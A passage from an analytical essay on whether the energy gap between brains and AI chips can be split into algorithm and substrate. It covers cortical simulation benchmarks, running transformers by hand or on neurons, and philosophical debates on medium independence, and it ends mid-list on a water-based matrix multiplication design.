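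The low figures at the top of the table are less impressive than they look because those chips did easier work. Among the neuromorphic machines considered in that 2018 comparison, only SpiNNaker and Loihi could support as many connections per neuron as the microcircuit has. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that BrainScaleS-2, an analogue system with 131,072 synapses per chip, would need more than 2,000 chips for the model. An earlier BrainScaleS machine, which spreads its analogue neurons over a whole silicon wafer, has run a reduced version of the model. Senk and colleagues report that it used 12 nanojoules per event, about the same as the IPUs. An analogue neuron can use very little energy, but that saving has yet to carry over to networks as densely connected as real cortex.

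### Scattered spikes and reused weights

The microcircuit needs very little arithmetic. Updating one neuron takes around ten operations. Across the whole network, neuron updates take about eight operations per synaptic event, and delivering the event takes one more addition. At the energy of a 16-bit operation on Rubin, these nine operations would take about 4 picojoules. The IPUs used over 3,000 times as much. Conversions from FLOP/s to watts could similarly underestimate energy use, since the microcircuit scaled up to 86 billion neurons would need about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

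Most of the work is delivering the spikes. In a single time step, only about 25 of the 77,169 neurons fire, but each spike goes to nearly 4,000 other neurons scattered at random through the network. For each target, the program looks up a weight and a delay, then adds the weight to the target's input at the right future step. It uses the weight for only that one addition, then doesn't use it again until the sending neuron next fires, on average about a third of a second later.

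Conventional processors handle this pattern badly because they keep recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache, which helps only if the program soon needs the same data or data stored near it. Whenever a cache lookup fails, the core waits for slower memory while still drawing power. Kurth and colleagues compared two ways of placing the same 64 threads on a server. When the threads sat close together and shared caches, 43% of lookups failed. When they were further apart and each had more cache, 25% failed and the simulation ran faster.

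Lindqvist and Podobas found the same bottleneck on their FPGA. Updating more neurons at once hardly changed the run time, but moving spike delivery from external memory to on-chip memory cut the best time for one simulated second from 4.6 seconds to 0.8.

The IPUs take this approach further. Each of their 5,888 cores has its own small memory, and together these hold the entire model. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, but spike delivery was still the slowest phase. The cores must wait for one another at each step, and Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread has almost seven times as many synapses to process as the average one. Using eight IPUs instead of four slowed the simulation to 15.6 times real time at best, because the spikes had further to travel.

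A language model's weights, by contrast, sit in large tables that the chip reads in a predictable order, so it can fetch the next block while it works on the current one. If 512 requests pass through a layer as a batch, one fetch can serve 512 multiplications, while the same fetch in the microcircuit serves one addition. Rubin's figure of 0.2 picojoules depends on this kind of reuse, and a chip that fetched a new weight for every multiplication would use far more energy.

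A chip could also batch brain simulations by running many copies of the same circuit with different inputs, but the copies would seldom use the same weight at the same time. Each neuron fires in about one step out of 3,000, so the chip would have to run about 3,000 copies for each weight to be used once per step on average. The copies would also need identical synapses, so they couldn't each learn from their own experience.

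Another way to avoid scattered memory access is to ignore the sparseness and multiply every possible connection at every step, as a dense neural network does. The microcircuit has about 6 billion possible pairs of neurons and 10,000 steps per simulated second. Leaving out the delays, that is 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> multiplications and additions, which would take about 12 joules at Rubin's peak efficiency with 8-bit numbers. The IPUs used 12.6 joules, so the dense version would save almost no energy. Each multiplication would use much less energy than the IPUs used per synaptic event, but there would be about 62,000 multiplications for every synaptic event that actually occurs.

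Brains avoid the problem because each synapse stores its own strength where the signal arrives, so nothing has to be fetched. The large substrate factor for the microcircuit therefore reflects a mismatch between sparse, irregular activity and chips that read weights from memory. It is a poor guide to how silicon would perform with an algorithm that reused the same weights many times.

### Whether a better program exists

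Reproducing every spike on a chip may be a wasteful way to do what the brain does. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor would take far more energy than adding the numbers directly, and the difference would come from the algorithm, not the computer's chips. Carlsmith notes of his own estimates that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way, so a working simulation can show that some amount of computation is enough but not that it is necessary.

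The microcircuit offers some support for this view. Senk and colleagues note that a mean-field theory, which describes the average behaviour of populations of neurons, reproduces the main statistics of the network's activity without simulating individual neurons. A simulation can also replace the individual weights with one value per population and regenerate the random connections as needed instead of storing them. Both shortcuts greatly reduce memory traffic.

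However, the benchmark tests only the statistics of the spikes. The model performs no task that could be scored, so a shortcut that passes the test might discard whatever real cortex computes. The strengths of individual synapses presumably matter a great deal in a brain that has learned something. Senk and colleagues similarly point out that a simulator must be able to store and change each synapse's strength to model learning.

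The best reply to the objection is that no one knows of a better program. To write one, programmers would have to know which details of the tissue matter to its function, and neuroscientists don't yet agree on that. The measured 13 nanojoules is therefore a fair figure for the most efficient known way to run this model in full on current chips, but a poor guide to the least energy a chip would need to do the same job as the cortex. If Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s were enough, and the software kept a Rubin GPU working at its peak, the substrate factor for a whole brain would be only about 25.

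A faithful simulation could also need more energy than the microcircuit does. The standard model has fixed synapses, and its neurons have no branches. On SpiNNaker, adding even a simple learning rule reduced both the number of neurons a core could handle and the rate of input they could receive, by a factor of 7 with 2018 software and 2.5 with a better arrangement. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats neurons with five compartments, each with its own ion channels, as a moderately complex case that probably captures some of the computing that branches do. If the brain's abilities depend on such details, 450,000 may be too low.

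Engineers could lower the energy figure by adapting the algorithm to the chip, for example by grouping spikes, simplifying the wiring or sharing weights among neurons. Each change would make the program faster but less like the brain. If engineers took these changes far enough, they would end up with dense tables of shared weights that the chip multiplies in large batches, which is roughly how a transformer already works. The program would then use little energy, but it would no longer be running the brain's algorithm.

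## Running a transformer on neurons

Published estimates are rare for the other crossed pairing, running a transformer on neurons. This could mean a person working through the model's arithmetic by hand, living tissue wired to carry out the same operations, or tissue that does something functionally similar. The energy required differs by many orders of magnitude across these three cases.

### Arithmetic by hand

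A person with enough paper and patience could run a language model by hand, since it takes only arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B, the small open model from the H100 and H200 tests described earlier, has about 3 billion weights. It uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a person would have to do about 3 billion of each for every token. Attention to earlier tokens adds little arithmetic when the text is short.

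Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives manual calculation times of 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. At 87 seconds per weight, one token would take 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 8,300 years without a break. A 20-watt brain would use 5.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> joules (1.45 gigawatt-hours) in that time. The GPUs used 4.1 to 6.7 joules per token, about a trillion times less. Sharing the work among many people would save time but not energy. Computing 35 tokens by hand would take as much energy as Zador and colleagues estimate for training a frontier model.

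Five digits are more than the model needs, because a 16-bit number holds only about three. People are also much faster at products they know by heart. In *The Influence of verbalization on the pattern of cortical activation*, participants solved multiplication problems in 0.77 seconds on average, with an error rate of 4.6%. At that speed, if the additions took no time, a token would require 73 years and 4.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules. That is still about ten billion times the energy a GPU uses, and nearly 140 million of the products would be wrong.

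Hand calculation gives an upper bound on the energy neurons would need, because it would work if someone caught the errors, but it is a poor estimate of what neurons could do. *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2016) counts at least five steps in multiplying two two-digit numbers, and holding the intermediate results in mind puts a heavy load on working memory. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a brain has roughly 10<sup>16</sup> synaptic events during the 80 seconds that one five-digit multiplication takes. Almost all of them go towards seeing, remembering, staying alive and emulating digital arithmetic. Simulating every spike on a chip is wasteful in a similar way, because there the digital hardware has to emulate neurons.

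### Wiring tissue for the same operations

Neurons could do the arithmetic directly, without a person who understands numbers. According to *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025), Küchler and colleagues built logic gates by shaping cultured neurons into a pathway with two inputs and one output. One was a NAND gate, which gives a signal unless both inputs are on. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone, so in principle enough of this tissue could run a transformer exactly.

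The brain's 80 billion neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on 20 watts, or about 0.36 billionths of a joule per spike. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes about 1,000 NAND gates. If each gate were a single neuron that fired once, a token would take roughly 1,000 joules, about 150 to 250 times as much as on the GPUs. This assumes the gates never fail. A token would involve 3 trillion gate operations, so a failure rate of one in a billion would produce 3,000 errors per token.

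Building logic gates from neurons also makes poor use of them, because a synapse already does something like a multiplication and the receiving neuron adds the results. If one synaptic event could do the work of one weight, each token would take 0.0001 to 0.001 joules, thousands of times less than on a GPU. Whether tissue could come near this depends on how well it meets the transformer's other requirements.

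The first difficulty is numerical precision. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a neuron has to express a number by how many spikes it sends or when it sends them. Counting up to 255, the largest 8-bit number, takes 2.5 seconds at 100 spikes a second. If the average number were half that size, the energy would rise to between 0.01 and 0.1 joules per token. Stored weights are less of a problem, since Olin-Ammentorp puts a synapse's capacity at 4.7 bits and some models run well on 4-bit weights. But synapses release their signal only some of the time. Averaging over several synapses reduces this noise, but halving it takes four times as many synapses. Transformers tolerate some noise, and nobody knows how many extra synapses one would need.

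A transformer also needs its weights to stay the same from one token to the next. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes living networks as adaptive, noisy and non-stationary, so the same input can produce a different response later. This adaptability helps with learning but harms a program that relies on fixed weights. There is also no known way to set billions of synapses to chosen strengths, although 300,000 neurons with 10,000 synapses each would have one for every weight in Llama-3.2-3B. Batching would be harder than on a GPU, because tissue would need a separate, identical copy of each synapse for every token it processed at the same time.

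Attention requires a memory of the whole context. Llama-3.2-3B stores about 57,000 numbers for every token and uses them again for each later token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs 57 million numbers, which must be written quickly, kept accurately and cleared before the next text. Neurons would have to hold them through continued firing or rapid changes to synapses.

The slowness of neurons matters less than one might expect, because all the synapses in a piece of tissue can work at once. A neuron takes a few milliseconds per step and a chip under a nanosecond, a difference of more than a million times, but a GPU serving one user spends about 2 milliseconds per token just reading this model's weights. The delay in tissue would come from sequential steps. The model has 28 layers with several of these steps in each, or around 200 in total. At 10 milliseconds a step, a token would take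 2 seconds, which is slower than speech but usable. If every step had to wait for neurons to count to 255, a token would take over eight minutes.

### Attention from neurons and astrocytes

Tissue might avoid some of these difficulties by computing attention in its own way. *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) describes how neurons and astrocytes could do this. Astrocytes are brain cells that respond to nearby synapses with changes in their internal calcium rather than by firing spikes. A single human astrocyte can cover between 270,000 and 2 million synapses and can strengthen or weaken them.

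In a transformer, each token *t* has three lists of numbers: a query *q*<sub>t</sub>, a key *k*<sub>t</sub> and a value *v*<sub>t</sub>. Attention compares the token's query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

attention(*t*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(*k*<sub>i</sub> · *q*<sub>t</sub>) *v*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*k*<sub>j</sub> · *q*<sub>t</sub>)

Both sums run over all the tokens, including ones that are no longer present as input. A synapse responds only to what is happening there at that moment, so it is hard to see how tissue could compute either sum.

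Kozachkov and colleagues solve this by alternating between writing and reading. Their network has a layer of hidden neurons whose response φ satisfies φ(*x*) · φ(*y*) ≈ exp(*x* · *y*) for any two inputs *x* and *y*. During writing, the tokens arrive one at a time, and each changes the synapses leaving the hidden layer by an amount proportional to *v*<sub>i</sub> times φ(*k*<sub>i</sub>). This is Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. Meanwhile, the connections from the hidden neurons to the astrocyte add up the φ(*k*<sub>i</sub>).

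During reading, the synapses stay fixed and the hidden layer responds to a query. The synapses produce the top sum in the formula, and the astrocyte's calcium level gives the bottom one. The astrocyte divides the strength of the synapses by that level, and the output is approximately the transformer's attention. The synapses hold a running total that takes up the same space however long the text is, so the circuit doesn't need to store each token separately.

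The approximation improves as the hidden layer gets wider. In simulations, the circuit's output was very close to the transformer's when the hidden layer was 5 to 10 times as wide as the list of numbers representing a token. Kozachkov and colleagues also copied weights from the first block of ALBERT, a small language model, and fed the circuit the first 200 words of their own abstract. With enough hidden neurons, the astrocyte's responses matched the sum in the denominator of ALBERT's attention. A similar test with an image model worked too. *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023) proves that a version of the circuit whose activity changes continuously settles at the output of attention.

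These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody has built the circuit from living cells. The model assumes that some chemical signal switches the whole network between writing and reading, that an astrocyte responds in proportion to the neurons' activity, and that its calcium evens out across all the synapses involved. It also requires the connections between neurons and astrocytes to change quickly. Researchers have seen these connections change, but not in under a second. Kozachkov and colleagues suggest this may be due to the limits of calcium imaging. They also propose a version without astrocytes, in which an inhibitory neuron does the division, but neuroscientists disagree about whether inhibition can do this.

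The paper discusses the circuit's speed but doesn't estimate its energy use. Astrocytes respond within a few hundred milliseconds, so 28 layers in sequence would take around 8 seconds per token. The construction makes it plausible that neural tissue could follow the main steps of a transformer, which is a stricter test than producing similar results. If similar results were enough, a person writing a sentence would already count as running a transformer on neurons, and the energy used would be exactly the brain's own.

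### Computing with cultured neurons

Living neurons already perform simple computing tasks in the laboratory. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kagan and colleagues connected a culture of human cortical neurons to the video game Pong. Electrodes signaled the state of the game to the culture and read its activity as moves, and its play adapted within minutes. The Australian company Cortical Labs now sells a computer called the CL1, which keeps such a culture alive on a chip, and advertises that its neural systems need "minimal energy".

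The whole device uses about as much power as a human brain. Zhou and colleagues, who work at the company and at Honda's research institute, measured 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts for supporting and communicating with the cells. Some of their cultures started with 200,000 neurons, and a brain has about 400,000 times as many. At the brain's average power per neuron, those cells would use around 50 millionths of a watt, so nearly all the energy goes to the equipment around them. The 22.7 watts doesn't include the energy used to grow the cells, which matured for 60 days before testing.

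In the same study, cultures learned to steer towards food in a simulated grid. The team tried 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings over about 4,000 hours. With the best 1% of settings, the share of correct moves rose from 39% to 53% over five short episodes, compared with 33% for chance. Chips without cells did far worse than chance. The cultures scored 18–25% higher than a small artificial network given the same number of moves, and the network needed at least four times as many episodes to match them. This is evidence that neurons can learn from little experience, but it doesn't show that they save energy.

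In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used a CL1 culture of about 800,000 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, and a conventional program read the answer from the spikes. The best session reached 95.6% accuracy, but the figure fell to 50.6% with four kinds of image. Results were also worse with electrodes whose signals drifted.

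A session of 1,000 images took about three hours. At 22.7 watts, that is 245 joules per image, more than the 184 joules that Chung and colleagues measured for an average chat response. Including the three-hour rest after each session doubles the energy per image. At the brain's average power per neuron, the neurons alone would use about 0.002 joules per image, so counting life support raises the energy per image by a factor of about 100,000.

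Grouping the units in a rack doesn't reduce the power per culture. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) describes a rack of 20 CL1 units in Singapore. By the company's figures, a single unit draws about 25 watts, but a full rack draws 800 to 1,000, or 40 to 50 watts per culture. Cortical Labs has also used cultured neurons to direct a robot dog to a target, but *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes the technology as not yet particularly fast or efficient. These cultures adapted to feedback in ways that researchers can't yet write as a program, and none of them ran a transformer.

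### What an unbuilt pairing can support

There is no agreed design for running a transformer on neurons, so rough estimates of the energy needed for one token of Llama-3.2-3B span more than 16 orders of magnitude. Engineers can estimate a chip's energy use before anyone makes it because they have a design and know roughly how much energy each part will use.

| How neurons run the model | Joules per token |
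|---|---|
| A person multiplying five-digit numbers | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| A person recalling simple products, additions free | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| One neuron per logic gate, no failures | 1,000 |
| Synapses as multipliers, numbers sent as spike counts | 0.01–0.1 |
| One synaptic event per weight | 0.0001–0.001 |
| *For comparison: measured on GPUs* | 4–7 |

The evidence supports the claims that people are vastly less efficient than chips at explicit arithmetic, that today's cultured-neuron computers use a lot of energy for very simple tasks when life support is included, and that attention has a plausible form in neural tissue. It doesn't support the claim that neurons in general would be bad at running a transformer. The rows for synapses don't support the claim that neurons would be good at it either, because those rows leave out noise, life support and the problem of setting the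 weights.

An attribution that changes the algorithm first needs an energy estimate for a transformer running on neurons. With the top row's estimate, moving the transformer from neurons to silicon cuts energy use by 12 orders of magnitude. With the bottom row's, the same move raises it by three to five, so even the direction of the substrate's effect is unknown. A Shapley average would include half of that uncertainty, or about eight orders of magnitude. A usable estimate would have to specify how the neurons represent numbers, how the weights get into the synapses and which equipment is counted. The resulting split would apply only to that design, not to neurons in general.

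## Whether the brain has an algorithm apart from its tissue

Any estimate for a crossed pairing assumes that the brain's algorithm can be separated from its tissue. Engineers design computers with this separation, but researchers disagree about whether the brain, which nobody designed, has it too.

### Marr's levels

The best-known reason to expect that the brain's algorithm can be separated from its tissue is a scheme by the vision scientist David Marr. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) described four levels at which one can study a system that processes information. From top to bottom, they are the computation (the problem the system solves), the algorithms that solve it, mechanisms such as adders and memories, and components such as transistors or neurons. Marr called the levels nearly independent. Tomaso Poggio, who worked out the scheme with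 Marr, shortens the list to computations, algorithms and hardware in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012). He illustrates the levels' independence with a software engineer, who can do the job without knowing much about the hardware.

That makes it possible to study an algorithm without studying neurons. To split the energy gap, the algorithm's contribution to it would also have to be independent of the hardware. Marr did not claim this. In his account, the problem determines the computation, but the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms.

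His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal or an image into waves of different frequencies. The fast Fourier transform suits someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers, while an optical method suits someone with a laser and photographic plates. In the optical method, light from every point of the image reaches every point of the result at once. A computer that copied this literally for an image with a million points would do about 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications, about 50,000 times the roughly 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> that the fast Fourier transform needs. A lens, in turn, can't follow the fast Fourier transform's sequence of steps.

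Marr's mechanisms are also hard to classify as either algorithm or hardware. They include memories that find an item by its address and memories that find it by its content, and that difference could belong to either category. Poggio now thinks researchers should pay more attention to the connections between levels than he and Marr did in the 1970s.

### Four features that fit on either side

Suppose the efficiency gap for some task is a factor of 10,000, and everyone agrees that a factor of 10 comes from the algorithm and another factor of 10 from the substrate. The remaining factor of 100 comes from a feature that could be counted as either. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm's share of the gap is 75% if the feature counts as algorithm and 25% if it counts as substrate. The brain has at least four features of this kind.

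Synapses store their strengths where the brain uses them, so the brain doesn't have to fetch them. If a chip uses 1 unit of energy for a multiplication and 100 to fetch the weight, fetching raises the energy per multiplication by a factor of 101. If fetching is a step in the algorithm, the transformer's algorithm has a step that the brain's lacks, and the factor is due to the algorithm. If the algorithm is only "multiply each input by its weight", both systems follow it, and the factor is due to the chip. Batching is also hard to classify, because using each fetched weight for 100 inputs reduces the energy to 2 units per multiplication, and this could count as a better algorithm or as better use of the hardware.

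Sparse firing can shift the split much further. In the cortical simulation described earlier, four chips used about 13 nanojoules per synaptic event. If only these events count as operations, the algorithm is very efficient and the chips are very inefficient. But one could also say that the algorithm multiplies every possible connection at every time step and the hardware skips the zeros. The same run then contains 62,000 times as many operations, which makes the algorithm look less efficient and the chips more efficient by that factor. Chip makers already count this way in their "sparse" performance figures.

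Noise is harder to assign to either algorithm or hardware because it involves the precision a task needs. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta illustrates the trade-off between information and reliability with an arm used for signalling. The arm conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and three bits if an observer can tell eight angles apart, but neighbouring angles are easier to confuse. She cites a 1998 analysis by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who found that analogue computing can in principle use far less energy and far fewer components than digital computing, but that digital signals are much less noisy.

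The size of the analogue advantage depends on how much precision the algorithm needs. If an analogue device reduces noise by averaging, each extra bit of precision takes four times as much energy, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as much. In a simple digital multiplier, the work grows with the square of the number of bits, so the same change takes 4 times as much. An analogue device that used a hundredth of the digital energy at 4 bits would therefore use about two thirds of it at 8 bits and twice as much at 9. If a brain saves energy by working with noisy signals, one could credit the saving to a procedure that tolerates noise or to a material that uses less energy when it is noisy, but neither would save much without the other.

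Wiring raises the same difficulty. Which neurons connect to which looks like part of the algorithm, and the length of the fibres between them looks like part of the substrate, but the pattern of connections affects the length of the fibres. For example, a network might be a cube of a billion cells, 1,000 along each edge, with each cell connected only to its nearest neighbours. An engineer could put this network on a flat chip by laying out each vertical column of 1,000 cells as a patch about 32 cells wide. Cells in the same column could stay next to each other, but connected cells from neighbouring columns would now be about 32 cells apart, so the average wire would be over 20 times as long. The engineer might blame the flat chip for the extra length, while a programmer might blame the algorithm for needing a three-dimensional network, since one designed for a flat surface would have had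 short wires.

If each of these four features accounted for a factor of ten, researchers could credit the algorithm with anything from none to all of the four orders of magnitude, using the same measurements. A stated rule for classifying each feature as algorithm or hardware would make the results consistent. But the rule would be a convention, and two researchers with different conventions could report opposite splits for the same brain and machine.

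### Mortal computation

Keeping programs separate from machines takes energy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains that digital computers use a lot of power and need precise manufacturing, which lets the same model run on many different machines. He calls such a model immortal because its knowledge survives the loss of any one machine.

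In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving up the separation of software from hardware, an approach he calls mortal computation. No two analogue devices are quite alike, and engineers normally spend energy and money making them behave the same way. A network that learns on one particular device could instead adapt to its quirks and even exploit them. Such a device could run on very little power and would not have to be made precisely. But its learned settings would be useless on any other device, so the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

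The main technical obstacle is learning. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. This requires an accurate model of what the network computed, which nobody has for a device with unknown quirks. An alternative from 2022 doesn't need such a model, but in a test on small photographs, run on conventional hardware, its best version misclassified 41% of images, compared with 37% for backpropagation. According to Hinton, backpropagation still scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

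In a mortal computer, "the algorithm" could mean the learning procedure, which can move to a new device, or what the device has learned, which can't. Human brains are similar, since children inherit the ability to learn a language but not the languages their parents know. A crossed pairing is therefore conceivable if the brain's algorithm is its way of learning. If the algorithm is everything an adult brain has learned to do, it may not even run on another brain. Poggio suggests that an account of how a system learns may be deeper and more useful than one of what it has learned.

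Mortal devices can pass on knowledge by teaching a new device to imitate an old one's outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. Training each device separately also takes energy. Suppose training a digital model takes 50 gigawatt-hours, and an analogue device can learn the same things with a thousandth of that energy. A thousand analogue devices that each learned from scratch would use as much energy as the one digital training run, and a million would use a thousand times as much. They could still save energy overall if they used much less than the digital model after training.

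Thousands of digital copies can also learn together by training on different data and then averaging their weight changes, so that each copy learns from all the data. Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

### An argument from the cost of independence

Engineers can choose to build either of Hinton's two kinds of computer. Chirimuuta argues that evolution could not have produced a brain whose workings could be transferred to another material, because such a brain would have used too much energy.

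She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells, and that accounts for everything the system is known to be able to do. For a brain, that means all its cognitive abilities. "Feasibly" means with the resources that humans could reasonably expect to have, so a program that needed a data centre the size of Asia would fail the test. Today's digital computers pass it, since engineers could build machines from other materials that did the same tasks, though perhaps less efficiently.

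Her argument has five steps:

1. Energy and materials tightly constrained the evolution of nervous systems.
2. A signalling system gets the most out of its material by using as many of the material's physical properties as possible.
3. A system that can move to a fundamentally different material can't do this, because it has to ignore the properties that the two materials don't share.
4. It also needs resources to stop the ignored properties from interfering with the rest. Computers need fans, for example, so that heat doesn't disturb their signals.
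5. Practical medium independence is therefore far more costly than dependence, and is very unlikely to have evolved.

In *the case against medium independence*, Chirimuuta (2024) explains the second and third steps with an analogy. Suppose people want to send messages using the positions of sheep on a hillside. They could build paths with electric fences and assign a meaning to each position. This takes material and power, but any object that can move along a path could replace the sheep. Or they could let the sheep roam and gradually learn to read their natural movements. This takes less material and power and conveys more, but the code would no longer work if someone replaced the sheep with goats.

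Chemistry is the brain's equivalent of the sheep's natural behaviour. The effects of the molecules that synapses release depend on the shapes of particular proteins. Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that brains do most of their signalling with local chemical reactions, which use little energy, and save spikes, which use more, for fast messages over long distances. She sees no efficient way to reproduce these processes without the original chemistry.

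The first step is hard to dispute, but the last requires an estimate of how much more energy a brain would use if it were more independent of its material, and Chirimuuta gives none. Natural selection produces features that use a lot of energy when they are useful enough, such as the brain itself and the spike. A spike is all-or-nothing, so it leaves out much of the physical detail of the cell that sends it, which is roughly what an energy-efficient system would avoid under the third step. Leaving out detail also helps an animal's brain keep working through changes in temperature, blood chemistry and the cells themselves. Chirimuuta allows that brains must control noise, but she doesn't estimate how much independence from the material this brings.

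It is also uncertain whether running the brain's algorithm on silicon would be infeasible. If each event used as much energy as in the best cortical simulation, simulating a whole brain with simple model neurons would need at most about 9 megawatts, less than a hundredth of the capacity of the largest data centre site. Adding chemical detail could multiply that power by a hundred without exceeding the site's capacity. If it multiplied the power by a billion, Chirimuuta would clearly be right that the simulation is infeasible. She recommends making such estimates, which would also show whether the limit comes from today's power supplies or from physics.

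She thinks medium dependence explains why brains use so much less energy than digital AI, and cites figures of about 17 watts for a brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster. But the cluster may do far more work, and some language models use less energy per word than a speaker's brain. The size of the gap therefore can't by itself show that the brain depends on its material.

The philosopher Paul Thagard made a simpler argument in 2022, which Chirimuuta counts as a forerunner of her own. He reasoned that processing information depends on energy, and energy use depends on the material, so processing information depends on the material too. Both premises are true, but they are also true of ordinary computers, where the same program can use different amounts of energy on different chips, as the GPU tests showed. A difference in energy use therefore doesn't show that an algorithm can't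 run on different hardware.

Thagard's point about thresholds is stronger. An animal that can't find enough food for its brain dies, and people abandon a machine that needs more power than they can supply. When a difference in energy use crosses such a threshold, it determines which systems can exist. Chirimuuta states the same point more precisely as a condition of feasibility.

### Replies from Piccinini and Drayson

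Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who has long argued that computation is medium independent, and Neal Anderson replied in 2024 that Chirimuuta has shown something less controversial, namely that every physical computation depends on its material for its speed, heat and energy use. In their view, the same computation can still take place in other materials, just as a message in Morse code can travel as sounds or flashes of light. They accept that evolution made the brain efficient, but say this concerns how neurons carry out a computation and leaves open whether something else could carry it out too.

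Zoe Drayson defends a similar position. As Chirimuuta describes it, Drayson agrees that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information, but argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, which is not tied to any material. On this view, a brain that computes is medium independent in the same sense as a laptop.

Chirimuuta answers that this makes the claim empty. Formal systems are medium independent by definition, but it doesn't follow that the brain implements one. Engineers built digital computers to carry out formal systems that mathematicians had already described, whereas neuroscientists model a brain that already exists and leave out most of its detail. Even if the brain implements a formal system, running it in another material may not be feasible.

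Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "abstract", which Williams separates in *Two senses of medium independence*. A description can be abstract because it is a mathematical object, like the rules of chess, or because it leaves out details of a physical thing, like a simplified diagram of an engine. For the first kind, Williams cites the philosopher John Haugeland, who pointed out that people could play chess with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops. The game would still be chess, but it would take far more energy than moving wooden pieces. Billiards is different, because the size and texture of the balls and table affect the game.

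Some computations may depend on the particular physical parts that carry them out. Williams describes Corey Maley's argument about the differential analyser, a mechanical computer that solves equations with rotating parts. The amount of rotation represents a quantity, so Maley holds that an account of the computation must include the physical parts. Those who side with Piccinini can reply that a different mechanism could solve the same equation.

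*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) argues that certain neurotransmitters, the molecules that carry signals across synapses, are part of what the brain computes with. If so, there are three possible responses: deny that some of the brain's cognitive operations are computations, deny that existing mathematical theories describe what the brain computes, or accept that some computations depend on their medium. Under the first response, part of the brain's work has no algorithm in the usual sense, so none of the energy gap for that work can be attributed to the algorithm.

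Piccinini and Chirimuuta disagree less about the energy gap than they seem to. If Piccinini is right, the brain's algorithm could in principle run on silicon, so that crossed pairing would use some amount of energy. He doesn't claim that the amount would be small. If Chirimuuta is right, it would take more energy than people could supply. Both views are compatible with a very large interaction term, and neither gives a reason to think that energy use is separable.

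### Whether artificial networks count against Chirimuuta

Anderson and Piccinini treat the success of artificial neural networks as evidence for medium independence. Some networks that recognise images are also good models of the brain's visual system, so silicon seems able to carry out similar computations. Chirimuuta replies that such networks meet her first condition, because they run in a different material, but fail the second, because they track only the brain's electrical signals, and only roughly, and reproduce a limited number of its abilities. They also learn at very different rates from animals, which she connects to the chemical processes they omit.

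She also limits her conclusion to "human-like" general intelligence, meaning a system that reproduces all human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She accepts that artificial networks may already have an alien form of intelligence. A language model that matched people at every measurable task might therefore not refute her conclusion if it worked differently from the brain.

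The success of these networks does count against a broader claim that people might draw from her argument, that high-level abilities need living tissue. Networks of very simple units, with no neurotransmitters, can recognise objects, hold conversations and write programs. Their success also weakens her case indirectly, because if simple units are enough for so many abilities, much of the brain's chemistry may matter less to those abilities than one would expect if the brain used every property of its material. She acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model needs, and cites a highly simplified model of visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

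Her second condition is also stricter than an energy comparison requires. A description of the brain fails if it leaves out any known cognitive ability, whereas an energy comparison can cover one task at a time. The brain could be practically medium independent for recognising digits, so that its algorithm might be separable from its substrate for that task, even if it is medium dependent for learning a language from a few years of conversation.

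### Multiplying matrices with flowing water

All the examples so far involve fixed factors, such as 100 or 62,000. Changing the physical medium might also change how fast energy use grows with the size of the problem. *Matrix Multiplication in Quadratic Time and Energy?* (Valiant, 2023) gives a theoretical example using matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a transformer's arithmetic.

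A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns gives a third with *n*<sup>2</sup> entries. The method taught in schools uses *n* multiplications for each entry, or *n*<sup>3</sup> in all. Sharing the work among *n* computers cuts the time to about *n*<sup>2</sup>, but the total energy still grows as *n*<sup>3</sup>. The computer scientist Gregory Valiant designed a system in which time and energy both grow roughly as *n*<sup>2</sup>, ignoring factors that grow only with the logarithm of *n*.

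His design can use water, sand or light. It is enough to consider matrices of zeros and ones, since multiplying larger numbers can be reduced to several such cases. To multiply a matrix *A* by a single column of numbers *b*, the system works as follows:

1. For each column of *A*, a builder makes a branching tree of tubes that divides one unit of water equally among *n* outlets.
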